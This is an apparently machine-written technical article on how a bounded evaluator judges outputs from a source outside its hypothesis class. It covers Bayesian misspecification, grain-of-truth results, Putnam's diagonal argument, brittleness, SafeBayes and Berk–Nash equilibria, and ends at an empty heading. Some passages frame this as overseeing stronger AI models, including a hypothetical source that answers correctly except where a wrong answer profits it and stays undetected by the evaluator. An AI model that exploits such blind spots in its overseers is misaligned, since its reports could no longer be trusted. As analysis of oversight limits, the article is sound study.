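# How a bounded evaluator should reason about outputs beyond its own hypothesis class

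## What it means for a source to lie outside an evaluator's hypotheses

How to reason about outputs beyond one's own hypotheses is a problem in statistics, epistemology and computer science. It arises whenever a reasoner with limited knowledge or computing power has to judge something whose workings it cannot represent. Examples include a patient judging a specialist's diagnosis and a programmer reading code from an AI model that programs better than she does. Bayesian updating, the standard account of learning from evidence, mostly avoids the problem by starting with a list of possible explanations and assuming that the right one is on it.

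The *evaluator* is the bounded reasoner, human or machine, that judges the outputs. The *source* is whatever produces them, such as an expert, a machine, or a stronger model. The evaluator's *hypothesis class* is the set of models of the source that it can represent and compute with. Representing a model is not enough, because an evaluator that cannot work out what the model predicts has nothing to compare with the evidence.

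### Bayes' rule and the missing hypothesis

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after some evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability of h before the evidence, and P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence under h. P(e) is the average of P(e | h) over the whole class, weighted by the priors.

Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions. The evaluator's two hypotheses are that the source is an expert who is right 90% of the time and that it is a guesser who is right half the time. The evaluator initially gives the expert hypothesis a 20% probability. If the source gets the first question right, that probability rises to 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 31%. Two more right answers raise it to about 59%.

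Now suppose the source is right about everything except the questions on which it profits from a wrong answer, and none of those has come up yet. Neither of the evaluator's two hypotheses describes this source, but the calculation gives no sign of that. The two probabilities still add up to one, and with enough data the evaluator may become nearly certain of one of them. The true hypothesis had a prior of zero, and it stays at zero whatever the data, because the update rule only multiplies the prior.

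A learning problem is *realizable* when the true process is a member of the hypothesis class. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that, for a Bayesian, this means the prior gives the true environment some positive probability. The probability that the evaluator assigns to any run of evidence e is a prior-weighted average over the class, so it is at least P(h) × P(e | h) for every hypothesis h. Taking logarithms shows that the evaluator's total prediction loss exceeds that of h by at most log 1/P(h), however long the run. If h is true and has a prior of 20%, not knowing the truth at the start adds at most about 2.3 bits to the evaluator's total loss. If every hypothesis in the class is false, the same inequality holds, but it guarantees only that the evaluator will predict about as well as the best of them.

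A class that doesn't contain the true process is *misspecified*. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), a formal treatment of AI agents with wrong world models, uses a slightly stricter definition, which requires the true process to lie outside the closure of the class, so that no series of models in the class comes arbitrarily close to it. The stricter definition is sensible because there are some omissions no evaluator would ever notice. For example, the class of all coins with rational biases lacks a coin with bias 1/√2, but it contains coins with biases arbitrarily close to 1/√2.

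In game theory the corresponding property is a *grain of truth*, a phrase that goes back to Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993). Each player has beliefs about the other players' strategies, and those beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what the others really do. This is harder to arrange than ordinary realizability, since the others are also learning. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Let the class contain the strategies "cooperate until round t, or until the other defects, then defect forever", one for each t, together with the one that never defects first. A player who believes that the opponent is using one of these will find that its own best strategy is also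 one of these. Now add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The best strategy against the enlarged class is no longer a member of it. (A player who thinks it may be facing tit-for-tat might want to defect once and then return to cooperation, for instance, which none of the original strategies does.)

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the general pattern with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy lies in some class. The strategy that learns well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If Alice's strategy stays in the class, Bob's has to lie outside it, and Alice then faces a source she cannot represent. They conclude that realizability requires an agent to be more expressive than its surroundings, and that it fails when those surroundings include agents of similar or greater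 power.

### Why the evaluator cannot just add more hypotheses

An evaluator cannot, even in principle, ensure that the truth is in its class by enlarging the class to include everything. For any n, fewer than n hypotheses can each have a probability above 1/n, so only countably many can have positive probability, and the set of all strategies in an infinite game is uncountable. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* about the class of all strategies, which might seem to be a trivial solution to the grain of truth problem. The evaluator therefore has to leave something out, and two arguments bear on whether it could leave out only things that don't matter.

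Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is part of the world it models is too small to hold a fully detailed model of that world. Such a model would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself, which would leave no room for anything else. A memory of n bits has 2^n states, while a world that contains this memory and one more bit has 2^(n+1), so at least two states of the world must correspond to the same state of the memory. Enlarging the memory does not help, because the larger memory is also part of the world. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) works out a formal version in which the agent is a finite automaton running inside an unbounded computation, such as a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life. The surrounding computation always has greater capacity than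 the agent, whatever the agent's size.

The size argument rules out a complete inventory of the world, but not a correct hypothesis about it, because a short description can generate a very large object. Demski and Garrabrant allow that a small agent might know the true physics and the starting conditions. An evaluator also usually has to judge one source, not the universe, and a source as simple as a thermostat can easily fit within its hypotheses. The argument fully applies only when the source is as large as the evaluator or contains a model of the evaluator.

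The other argument is about computation, and it works even against sources with short descriptions. Hilary Putnam published it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which sought a formal measure of how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs it as a proof that no computable method of this kind can learn every computable pattern. For a sequence of zeros and ones it goes like this:

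1. Take any computable predictor, that is, any program that reads the sequence so far and returns a probability that the next symbol is 1.
2. Run it on the empty sequence. If it gives 1 a probability above one half, write 0. Otherwise write 1.
3. Run it again on what is now written, choose the next symbol by the same rule, and continue forever.
4. The resulting sequence is computable, because steps 1 to 3 are a program for it. Yet the predictor never gives the symbol that actually comes next a probability above one half.

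After k 1s in n symbols, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next symbol is 1. We can build a sequence that defeats this rule by writing 1 whenever that probability is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The probabilities begin 1/2, 2/3, 2/4, 3/5, so the sequence begins 1, 0, 1, 0, and it alternates forever. The pattern is simple, but the rule never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2. Adding "alternating sequence" to the hypotheses makes a new predictor, which has a defeating sequence of its own.

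Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction avoids Putnam's argument by giving up computability. His predictor averages over all programs, weighting short ones more heavily, and converges on every computable process. But no program can compute it exactly. A program can only approximate the underlying probabilities from below, with no way to determine the size of the error. Sterkenburg argues that the theory still fails to define a universal learner. Prediction uses conditional probabilities, which are ratios, and these ratios cannot be approximated from below, so Putnam's construction applies again at the next level of computability. A similar problem arises when the predictor also acts. AIXI is an idealised agent that plans with a prior like Solomonoff's. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is harder to compute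 than any environment in its hypothesis class, so a history that includes its own actions is unrealizable for it.

The defeating sequence is specific to one predictor, and nothing makes the weather follow it. But a source that can predict the evaluator and gains by surprising it has a reason to produce that sequence. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road still under construction when the builders will see the map and then build the road to prove it wrong. Even a better cartographer could not draw a correct map in that situation.

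### Reflective oracles and their price

Players in a game are in roughly the mapmaker's position, since each tries to predict others who are trying to predict it. If two players simulate each other, the simulations never end. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed a way to avoid this regress, and Leike and colleagues used it a year later to build a large class of strategies with a grain of truth.

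The device is a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary component that any program in the class may consult. Each query is whether a given program outputs 1 on a given input with probability greater than some number p. The oracle must return yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may reply at random.

That last permission removes the paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then output the opposite of what the reply implies. A definite yes or no would be false. But if the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case in which the rules permit a coin toss.

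The programs with access to one such oracle include every computable strategy and the best strategies for Bayesian players who are uncertain over that same class, so the players' beliefs can contain a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues, who repair gaps in the 2016 treatment, prove that such players in a known repeated game converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. When the game is unknown, the players need Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts on it for a while, then picks again.

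John Nachbar's theorem, one of the best known of several earlier impossibility theorems about the grain of truth, assumes that for every randomising strategy the class has a deterministic one that stays within its likely moves. The construction avoids the theorem because some strategies in the oracle class have no such deterministic counterpart, so it needs randomness to escape the result.

The oracle is at best *limit-computable*, which means that a program can make a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, but nobody running it can tell how close the current guess is. The players need unlimited computing time and must all use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this shared oracle hard to justify for real agents, although they speculate that members of a common culture might come near it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*,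 offer a different oracle that behaves more like Solomonoff's predictor, but it requires every agent to share the same prior, and a limit on queries per action means that agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

Wyeth and colleagues consider the grain of truth problem solved. Kosoy and Pathak, writing a year later and aware of that work, still call it open and describe the oracle results as progress. This disagreement hardly matters for a bounded evaluator. Results on reflective oracles show that equally powerful agents can model one another without contradiction, but they don't provide a hypothesis class that an evaluator with fixed computing resources can use.

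### Three ways to lack the true hypothesis

So some sources will lie outside the class. Why they do matters because different causes call for different remedies, and discussions of misspecification often conflate the causes. One of Putnam's examples is a row of objects in which the red ones occupy the prime-numbered positions.

An evaluator might know what primes are but never have thought to try them as a hypothesis. It could test the hypothesis within seconds if anyone mentioned it. Putnam's preferred method of induction suits this situation. It goes through the hypotheses that people have proposed so far and uses the first one that fits all the data. If the true hypothesis is ever proposed, the method will eventually settle on it for good. Putnam saw this as an advantage over Carnap's approach. Sterkenburg disagrees, arguing that no specific method, once its stream of proposals is fixed,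 can be computable and also converge on every computable truth. That seems right, but in practice a hint is still enough for an evaluator that already has the concepts.

A different evaluator can count and see colours but has no notion of divisibility. Telling it "the primes are red" doesn't help until someone has taught it what a prime is. This evaluator differs from the previous one in degree, since any evaluator that can follow the instructions of a general-purpose computer could in principle happen upon a program that tests for primes. In practice, an evaluator lacks a concept when it has no expression of that concept short enough to find.

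An evaluator may also be able to state the true hypothesis but unable to compute what it predicts. For example, the rule might be that position n is red when the number 2^(2^n) + 1 has an even number of prime factors. Anyone who knows school mathematics can understand this rule, but the number for position 100 has nearly 4 × 10^29 digits, so no one could write it out, let alone factor it. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this situation under the name *logical uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes. A textbook Bayesian has no such uncertainty, because she is assumed to know all the consequences of her beliefs. By the definition used here, the rule is outside the evaluator's class even though the evaluator can state it. The evaluator needs more computing power, a shortcut, or someone who can prove the answer to it, rather than hints or lessons.

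### Outputs that nobody can predict and outputs that nobody can recognise

The evaluator's task is to judge outputs, and it may not need a model of the source to do that. For example, an evaluator might ask a source for two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051. If the source answers 83 and 97, the evaluator can multiply them to confirm the answer, even if it has no idea how the source works and would not have found the numbers itself.

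Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when people cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. The classic cause is superior intelligence, as with Deep Blue's moves in chess, but a program that is worse than a person overall may also surprise her if it searches a part of the strategy space that people seldom examine. Superior intelligence doesn't always make an agent uncontainable, however. In tic-tac-toe, even a flawless program gets no more than a draw from anyone who has learned how to avoid losing, provided that it can act only on the board and cannot, for example, bribe a bystander.

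*Strong* cognitive uncontainability is worse for the evaluator, who can see the whole output and still not recognize its merit. Imagine a tenth-century householder who wants a cool house in summer. If an adviser proposes leading water from the stream through the living room, the householder may not have thought of it but can see at once why it might work. If the adviser instead hands over an exact drawing of a modern air conditioner, the householder has no reason to expect it to cool anything, because the design depends on electric motors and the relation between pressure and temperature, and the householder knows of neither. Arbital uses nearly the same example.

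The predicament depends on which tests are available and how well the domain is understood. Given a working machine and a power supply, the householder would recognise a cold room within the hour, without knowing any physics. A trial can replace understanding when its result is quick, visible and safe to discover. The same trial would not reveal a slow leak of poisonous refrigerant. Chemistry is understood well enough to rule out turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents, however clever the adviser who offers to do it. Human psychology is understood much less well, so a strange proposal there might succeed for reasons that nobody could check in advance.

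Computer science has exact terms for part of this gap between finding and checking. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat this as a rough definition of feasible. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a checker can verify in polynomial time. "Does this number have a factor between 2 and 1,000,000?" is an example, and the factor is the certificate. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It includes all of NP, since the machine can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

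The board game Hex, played on boards of any size, is a typical problem in PSPACE. A machine can decide whether the player to move has a forced win by exploring one line of play at a time, but convincing a weaker evaluator of the result is harder. A complete winning strategy needs a reply to every sequence of moves the opponent might try, so for a large board it is far too long to write down, and nobody knows of a short certificate that could replace it.

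## What Bayesian updating does when every hypothesis is false

An evaluator with no certificate to check must judge the source by its record, using whatever hypotheses it has. If all those hypotheses are false, Bayes' rule still gives an answer. As evidence accumulates, nearly all of the probability usually goes to the hypothesis that is, in a specific sense, closest to the truth. But that hypothesis may be a bad guide to the decision at hand, and in some large hypothesis classes the probability never settles on it.

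### Convergence on the closest hypothesis

The relevant sense of "close" is *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. If the observations follow a distribution p and a hypothesis gives them the distribution q, the KL divergence of q from p is

D(p, q) = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible observations x. It is the log-likelihood that an evaluator loses per observation, on average, by predicting with q when p is true. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero only when q equals p. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since D(p, q) and D(q, p) usually differ. It is infinite if q rules out something that p allows, so a single "impossible" observation eliminates a hypothesis for good, however well it predicted before.

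In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the *posterior* (the evaluator's probabilities after seeing the evidence) eventually concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. He named this set of hypotheses the asymptotic carrier. If the class contains the truth, the truth is the set's only member. Otherwise the set may have several members, and the posterior may keep shifting among them indefinitely.

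With two hypotheses, q₁ and q₂, and independent observations, each observation x multiplies the odds on q₁ by q₁(x)/q₂(x), which adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds. By the law of large numbers, the average amount added approaches D(p, q₂) − D(p, q₁). If q₁ is closer to the true distribution p by d nats, the odds in its favour grow roughly like e^(nd) after n observations. This growth depends only on the difference between the two divergences, so the odds can strongly favour q₁ even when both hypotheses are far from the truth.

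The same argument works for any finite list of hypotheses. It can fail for an infinite class because, although each bad hypothesis eventually loses its probability, there may always be another that has fitted the data so far by luck. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the theorem to very large classes by adding two conditions. The prior must put enough probability near the closest hypothesis, and the class must not be too complex, as measured by the number of sets of a certain kind needed to cover the rival hypotheses. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives a simpler proof and examples in which the prior puts positive probability on everything near the closest hypothesis but the posterior still fails to concentrate there.

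### A coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the evaluator considers only two heads rates, 0.25 and 0.75. The KL divergence from the truth is 0.274 nats for the first rate and 0.054 nats for the second, so the log-odds in favour of 0.75 grow by about 0.22 nats per toss on average. Each head triples the odds and each tail divides them by three. If the evaluator starts with even odds, then after 60 heads and 40 tails the odds are 3^20 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1, in favour of a false hypothesis.

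This evaluator predicts heads with 75% probability on the next toss, and further tosses will not bring the prediction closer to 60%. Comparing the expected 75 heads with the observed 60 would expose the error, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other. *Bayes factors*, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another, have the same limitation. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* illustrates it with a test of a success rate. One hypothesis is that the rate equals a fixed value, and the other is that it is below that value, with every lower rate equally likely. If all n trials succeed, the data favour the fixed value by n + 1 to 1, whatever the value is. If it were 1%, a hundred successes in a row would favour it by 101 to 1, because the only alternatives were lower.

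If the coin is fair, the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no drift and steps of about 1.1 nats. Random walks stray far from where they start, so the evaluator is unlikely to stay undecided. In 100 tosses, an excess of ten heads over tails is unremarkable, and it produces odds of 59,000 to 1. The evaluator ends up more than 99% sure of one hypothesis or the other in about 62% of runs of 100 tosses, and in about 96% of runs of 10,000. If the tossing continues forever, it will keep switching between being convinced of one hypothesis and being convinced of the other.

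Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, call this the fair-coin paradox. In their version the hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.6, and after a million tosses the posterior lies between 1% and 99% in fewer than 1% of datasets. They also changed 0.4 to 0.42, which makes that hypothesis slightly less wrong than 0.6, so that it must win eventually. With 1,000 tosses, however, the evaluator is still more than 99% sure of the worse hypothesis in about 15% of datasets. The chance of this error stays above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611. (It does not arise when both hypotheses err in the same direction, as 0.4 and 0.42 do.)

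Yang and Zhu tried to explain why Bayesian methods for reconstructing family trees of species routinely give probabilities close to 100%, even when different analyses of the same species support different trees. The first such analysis, of five species of great apes, gave its preferred tree a probability of 0.9999 from 739 DNA sites. The tree was plausible, but the confidence seemed excessive. Yang and Zhu suggest that in many such cases the candidate models are all wrong to nearly the same degree. If so, an evaluator can conclude little from a very high posterior probability alone, since it could come from chance differences between equally bad hypotheses.

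### When the closest hypothesis is good enough

The evaluator that believes the 60% coin lands heads 75% of the time will bet on heads at even money, which is the right decision. It will also accept a bet that risks $2 to win $1 on heads. It expects to gain 25 cents per toss but loses 20 cents on average. Whether the closest hypothesis is good enough depends on the bets on offer.

The closest hypothesis can also lead to a worse decision than one further away. Suppose the true rate of heads is 0.45 and the hypotheses are 0.2 and 0.55. The closer hypothesis is 0.55, with a divergence of 0.02 nats against 0.16. The posterior will settle on it, so the evaluator will bet on heads and lose more often than it wins. Believing 0.2 would have led it to make the better bet, on tails.

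In some important problems, the closest hypothesis is reliably useful. For example, an evaluator who only wants to fit a curve to noisy data may use a common method that assumes the noise follows a normal distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that, under suitable conditions, a Bayesian who makes this assumption will still find the right curve when the noise has some other distribution.

An evaluator that cares about rare events is worse off. If it models some quantity with a normal distribution, the closest normal distribution has the true mean and standard deviation. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) points out that this distribution can still underestimate the chance of a result six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of about 14 million. The paper acknowledges that a moderate amount of data would reveal this extreme case. A distribution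 that looks normal in the middle but has somewhat fatter tails would be much harder to detect, and it could still produce disasters that the evaluator considers practically impossible.

The same problem affects judgments about sources. Suppose the earlier source, which is right except when it profits from a wrong answer, profits from one on 1% of questions. If the evaluator's hypotheses are all of the form "the source is right at some fixed rate, whatever the question", the closest one is 99%. Its KL divergence from the truth is only 0.056 nats per question, about the same as for the 0.75 hypothesis on the 60% coin. But the evaluator will be 99% confident in the source on exactly the questions where the source is wrong. KL divergence is an average over the questions that come up, so an error about a rare kind of question hardly affects it, even when a lot depends on the answer.

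A posterior over false hypotheses can still help rule some of them out. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* describes a test that used an approximate Bayesian method to infer which of several models had produced a wiring diagram of brain cells. When the researchers removed the true model from the list, the probability went to one or two of the remaining models, apparently those most similar to the missing one. The models that received zero probability were almost all among the least similar, so the researchers could reject them with some confidence even without the right model on the list.

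### Classifiers that succeed by luck

The posterior can also fail to find the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford showed this in 2004 for classifiers, which are rules that assign one of two labels to each input. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, they constructed a problem in which one classifier is better than all the others and has substantial prior probability, but a Bayesian evaluator still makes more errors than that classifier, however much data the evaluator sees.

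Bayes' rule needs hypotheses that assign probabilities, but a classifier only gives labels. A standard way to convert a classifier into such a hypothesis is to assume that it has the same probability of error on every input. In Grünwald and Langford's problem, the good classifier errs on, say, 20% of the examples, while infinitely many bad classifiers err on 35%. The bad classifiers are all right on easy examples. On the "hard" examples, which make up 70% of the total, each bad classifier is independently right or wrong with equal probability.

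After 100 examples, about 70 of them hard, a given bad classifier has about a 1 in 2^70 chance of having made no errors. There are infinitely many bad classifiers, so some will have a perfect record anyway, and one of these probably appears within roughly the first 2^70 on the list. If the prior falls off slowly along the list, being that far down lowers the classifier's log prior by about 70 bits. The good classifier has made about 20 errors, which lower its log-likelihood by about 72 bits. So the lucky classifier has the higher posterior, and its lead grows with the sample. Like any bad classifier, it has a 35% chance of getting the next prediction wrong. When it does, another classifier with a perfect record takes its place.

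In this construction, the Bayesian's most probable classifier can have an error rate up to 16 percentage points higher than that of the best available classifier. Letting all the classifiers vote, weighted by their posterior probabilities, does not help if the bad ones do slightly worse than chance on hard examples. Grünwald and Langford also prove an upper limit on the Bayesian's average error rate. If the best classifier errs 1% of the time, their construction can push the Bayesian's error rate to about 4%, and no problem of this type can keep the average above about 8%.

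This failure depends on misspecification. The hypothesis built on the good classifier has the right error rate, but it is false because the other classifiers' features also carry information about the label. If it were true, the posterior would converge on it, by a classical theorem. The failure also requires an infinite hypothesis class, so it does not contradict the argument for finite lists. Enlarging the class to include all mixtures of its members would restore convergence, but the closest mixture might classify worse than the good classifier.

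An evaluator can instead score classifiers directly on the errors it wants to avoid. Grünwald and Langford prove that it will approach the best available error rate if it picks the classifier with the lowest sum of observed error rate and a penalty for low prior probability. The penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size.

### Regression and a slower learning rate

The classification problem is artificial, and Grünwald and Langford concede that their conversion is more usual for classifiers with real-valued outputs. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) looked for the same failure in linear regression, one of the most widely used methods in statistics. Linear regression models a number y as a weighted sum of other numbers, the covariates, plus noise. Their evaluator considered models with 0 to 50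 covariates and made the standard assumption that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

In one experiment the assumption was true. Only the first four covariates mattered, each with a weight of 0.1, and the noise had variance 1/40. The other experiment replaced about half the data points, chosen by a coin toss, with points at which y and all the covariates were exactly zero. The remaining points had noise with variance 1/20, which kept the overall variance at 1/40. The class still contained the correct weights, and the hypothesis with these weights was closest in KL divergence and best for prediction.

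Standard Bayesian inference did very well when the model was correct. With the added points, it predicted badly, chose models with far too many covariates, and overestimated its accuracy, even though those points lie exactly on the correct line. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed even more data when the evaluator considered up to 100 covariates instead of 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as strong evidence, though not proof, that it would never recover with unlimited covariates. Cross-validation and other standard ways of choosing a model also had serious problems.

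A rough calculation suggests why. An unnecessary covariate lets the evaluator fit some of the noise, which lowers its estimate of the noise variance. The lower estimate raises the likelihood of every point near the fitted line, including the points at zero, which lie near it under all of these models. Only half of the points contain noise to fit, but all of them contribute to the gain in likelihood. The gain from each unnecessary covariate is therefore about twice what it would be if the model were correct.

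The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to learn more slowly. They raise the likelihood to a power η, the *learning rate*, before multiplying it by the prior:

posterior ∝ likelihood^η × prior

Setting η to 1 gives ordinary Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 prevents learning. A value near one half would roughly cancel the doubled reward for unnecessary covariates. In a related experiment with polynomial curves, their method chose an η of about 0.4.

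Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. It tries a range of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and calculates the expected loss from predicting each new point with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then picks the value with the lowest total loss. The usual Bayesian approach would instead score the prediction of the whole posterior, averaged over hypotheses, which tends to select a value near 1. A mixture of many bad hypotheses can assign higher probability to the data than any single hypothesis in the class does, so the mixture's score can hide how badly the individual hypotheses predict.

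With SafeBayes, the evaluator needed about twice as much data in the experiment with the added points as in the one without them, roughly as expected when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes. An earlier theorem by Grünwald guarantees that a version of the method will converge on the closest hypothesis, but only if the ratios between the hypotheses' likelihoods are bounded. Grünwald and van Ommen call their test data "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data cause similar failures needs further study.

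A fixed learning rate does not remove the overconfidence in the coin example. With η at 0.4, the odds after 60 heads and 40 tails are still about 6,600 to 1 for a false hypothesis, and they keep growing. Slower learning helps an evaluator find the closest hypothesis in a large class, but that hypothesis is still false.

### Brittleness

An evaluator's conclusions can be completely wrong even when its hypotheses are nearly true. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan proved this for cases where the observations are continuous quantities, such as lengths, and the evaluator records them precisely enough. They measured the distance between models by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. An arbitrarily small change to the evaluator's model, measured this way, can move its posterior estimate to almost any value that the quantity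 being estimated could take. Two evaluators with almost identical models and the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions, however much data they have.

*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) gives an example with a single observation. An evaluator wants to know the average of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. It starts with a hypothesis for every number θ between 0 and 1, all equally probable. When θ is near 0 or 1, the quantity is usually near θ. After observing the value 0.5, the evaluator estimates that the average is 0.5.

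Now suppose we change every hypothesis with θ below 0.999 by dividing its probability density by a billion inside a tiny interval around 0.5. This barely changes any of the hypotheses, because the interval is so narrow. But the observation fell inside that interval, and only the hypotheses with θ above 0.999 still give it an appreciable probability. The estimate jumps to nearly 1. A similar change in the other direction would move the estimate to nearly 0.

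To the objection that nobody would use such a model, because building it requires knowing the data, Owhadi and colleagues reply that they are looking for the highest and lowest estimates over a whole set of priors (a credal set, in the terms of a later section), and that the worst prior in such an analysis always depends on the data. They add that the bad models are not isolated cases, and that there are more ways to go wrong as the number of data points increases. They also see a conflict between learning and robustness. If every hypothesis gave the data the same probability, no observation could mislead the evaluator, but it could not learn from the data either.

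A better reply is that the theorem depends on how one measures distance between models. Total variation ignores ratios between small probabilities, and Bayes' rule depends on those ratios. If "close" instead meant that two models' densities differ by at most 1% everywhere, replacing two hypotheses with close ones would change the likelihood ratio for a single observation by at most about 2%, although such factors multiply over many observations. KL divergence does not exclude the example, because it averages over all possible observations and the interval can be arbitrarily narrow.

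Another way to avoid the problem is for the evaluator to condition on having seen data *close* to what it actually saw, as Miller and Dunson (2015) propose in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*. An interval much narrower than the margin that counts as close could not have much effect. When they measure closeness by KL divergence, the result is approximately the same as raising the likelihood to a power below 1, so their argument also supports a slower learning rate.

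Owhadi and colleagues note that Bayesian conclusions are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, as when a source only answers yes or no. Their brittleness theorem shows that an evaluator cannot infer that its conclusions are nearly right just because its model is close to the truth in total variation. The theorem is about the worst case, though, and doesn't show that the models people use in practice are close to a disastrous one.

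### When the evaluator's choices shape its data

So far the evaluator has only watched, but in practice its decisions often affect what it sees next. A manager who stops giving an employee difficult work, for example, will learn nothing more about how the employee handles it. The "closest" hypothesis then depends on the evaluator's actions, which themselves depend on the hypothesis it believes.

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines a stable point of this process. A strategy is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if it is the best strategy given some belief that assigns positive probability only to the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence, with each action weighted by how often the strategy uses it. With several players, this must hold for each of them. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every finite game has at least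 one Berk–Nash equilibrium, and that if the behaviour of players who learn by Bayes' rule settles down, it settles on one.

Their first example is a monopolist who can charge a price of 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price, for revenues of 68 and 20. She should therefore always charge 2. She correctly believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but she underestimates how steep the line can be. If she always charges 2, the hypothesis that best fits her data implies that she would sell 10 units at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so she wants to switch. If she always charges 10, the hypotheses that fit her data imply that the low price is better. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 on 35 days out of 36 and 10 on the other. She believes that both prices earn about 67, and she keeps believing this even though she occasionally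 charges the high price and earns only 20 on average.

A false model can still lead to good decisions. Esponda and Pouzo also consider a worker whose tax rate rises with her income but who believes that each extra dollar is taxed at the same rate. She learns from her tax bills the average rate on an extra dollar around her present income, which is all she needs to choose the right amount of work. Another worker assumes that an extra dollar is taxed at her average tax rate, and she works too much because the average rate is lower than the rate she actually pays on that dollar.

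The example closest to the evaluator's situation is an instructor who sees a student perform, decides whether to praise or criticise, and then sees the student perform again. The two performances are independent, and the feedback has no effect. None of the instructor's hypotheses allows for a bad performance to be followed by a better one by chance. She tends to criticise after bad performances, which are usually followed by better ones, and to praise after good performances, which are usually followed by worse ones. The hypothesis that best fits her experience is therefore that criticism helps and praise does harm. As a result, she criticises even some above-average performances, and more data of this kind confirms her belief. Only the penalty for giving undeserved criticism restrains her, and as that penalty approaches zero she ends up criticising everyone.

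## Finding out that every hypothesis is false

Bayes' rule would never lead that instructor to doubt her whole set of hypotheses. The posterior always sums to one over the set, so her hypotheses can't all lose probability together, even if they are all false. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes an idealised "Bayesian agent" that is certain one of its hypotheses is exactly true. The statistician who uses this agent isn't certain of that, and must find some other way to check whether all the hypotheses are false.

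The data contain evidence of the failure, but updating discards it. Bayes' rule divides by P(e), which measures how well the class as a whole predicted the evidence. For the 60% coin, an evaluator convinced of the 0.75 hypothesis should expect a total prediction loss of about 56 nats over 100 tosses, but 60 heads and 40 tails give a loss of about 73. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses is extremely improbable, so a low P(e) is not alarming by itself. It has to be compared with the values that the hypotheses imply, and Bayes' rule doesn't make that comparison.

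An evaluator that adds a hypothesis called "none of the above" has no way to calculate the probability of the evidence if all its other hypotheses are false, and it needs that probability to update the new hypothesis. If it makes up a number, such as one half for each toss, it has only added the hypothesis of a fair coin. Gelman and Shalizi warn that the number matters, since a catch-all hypothesis can change the posterior a lot.

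### Comparing the data with simulations

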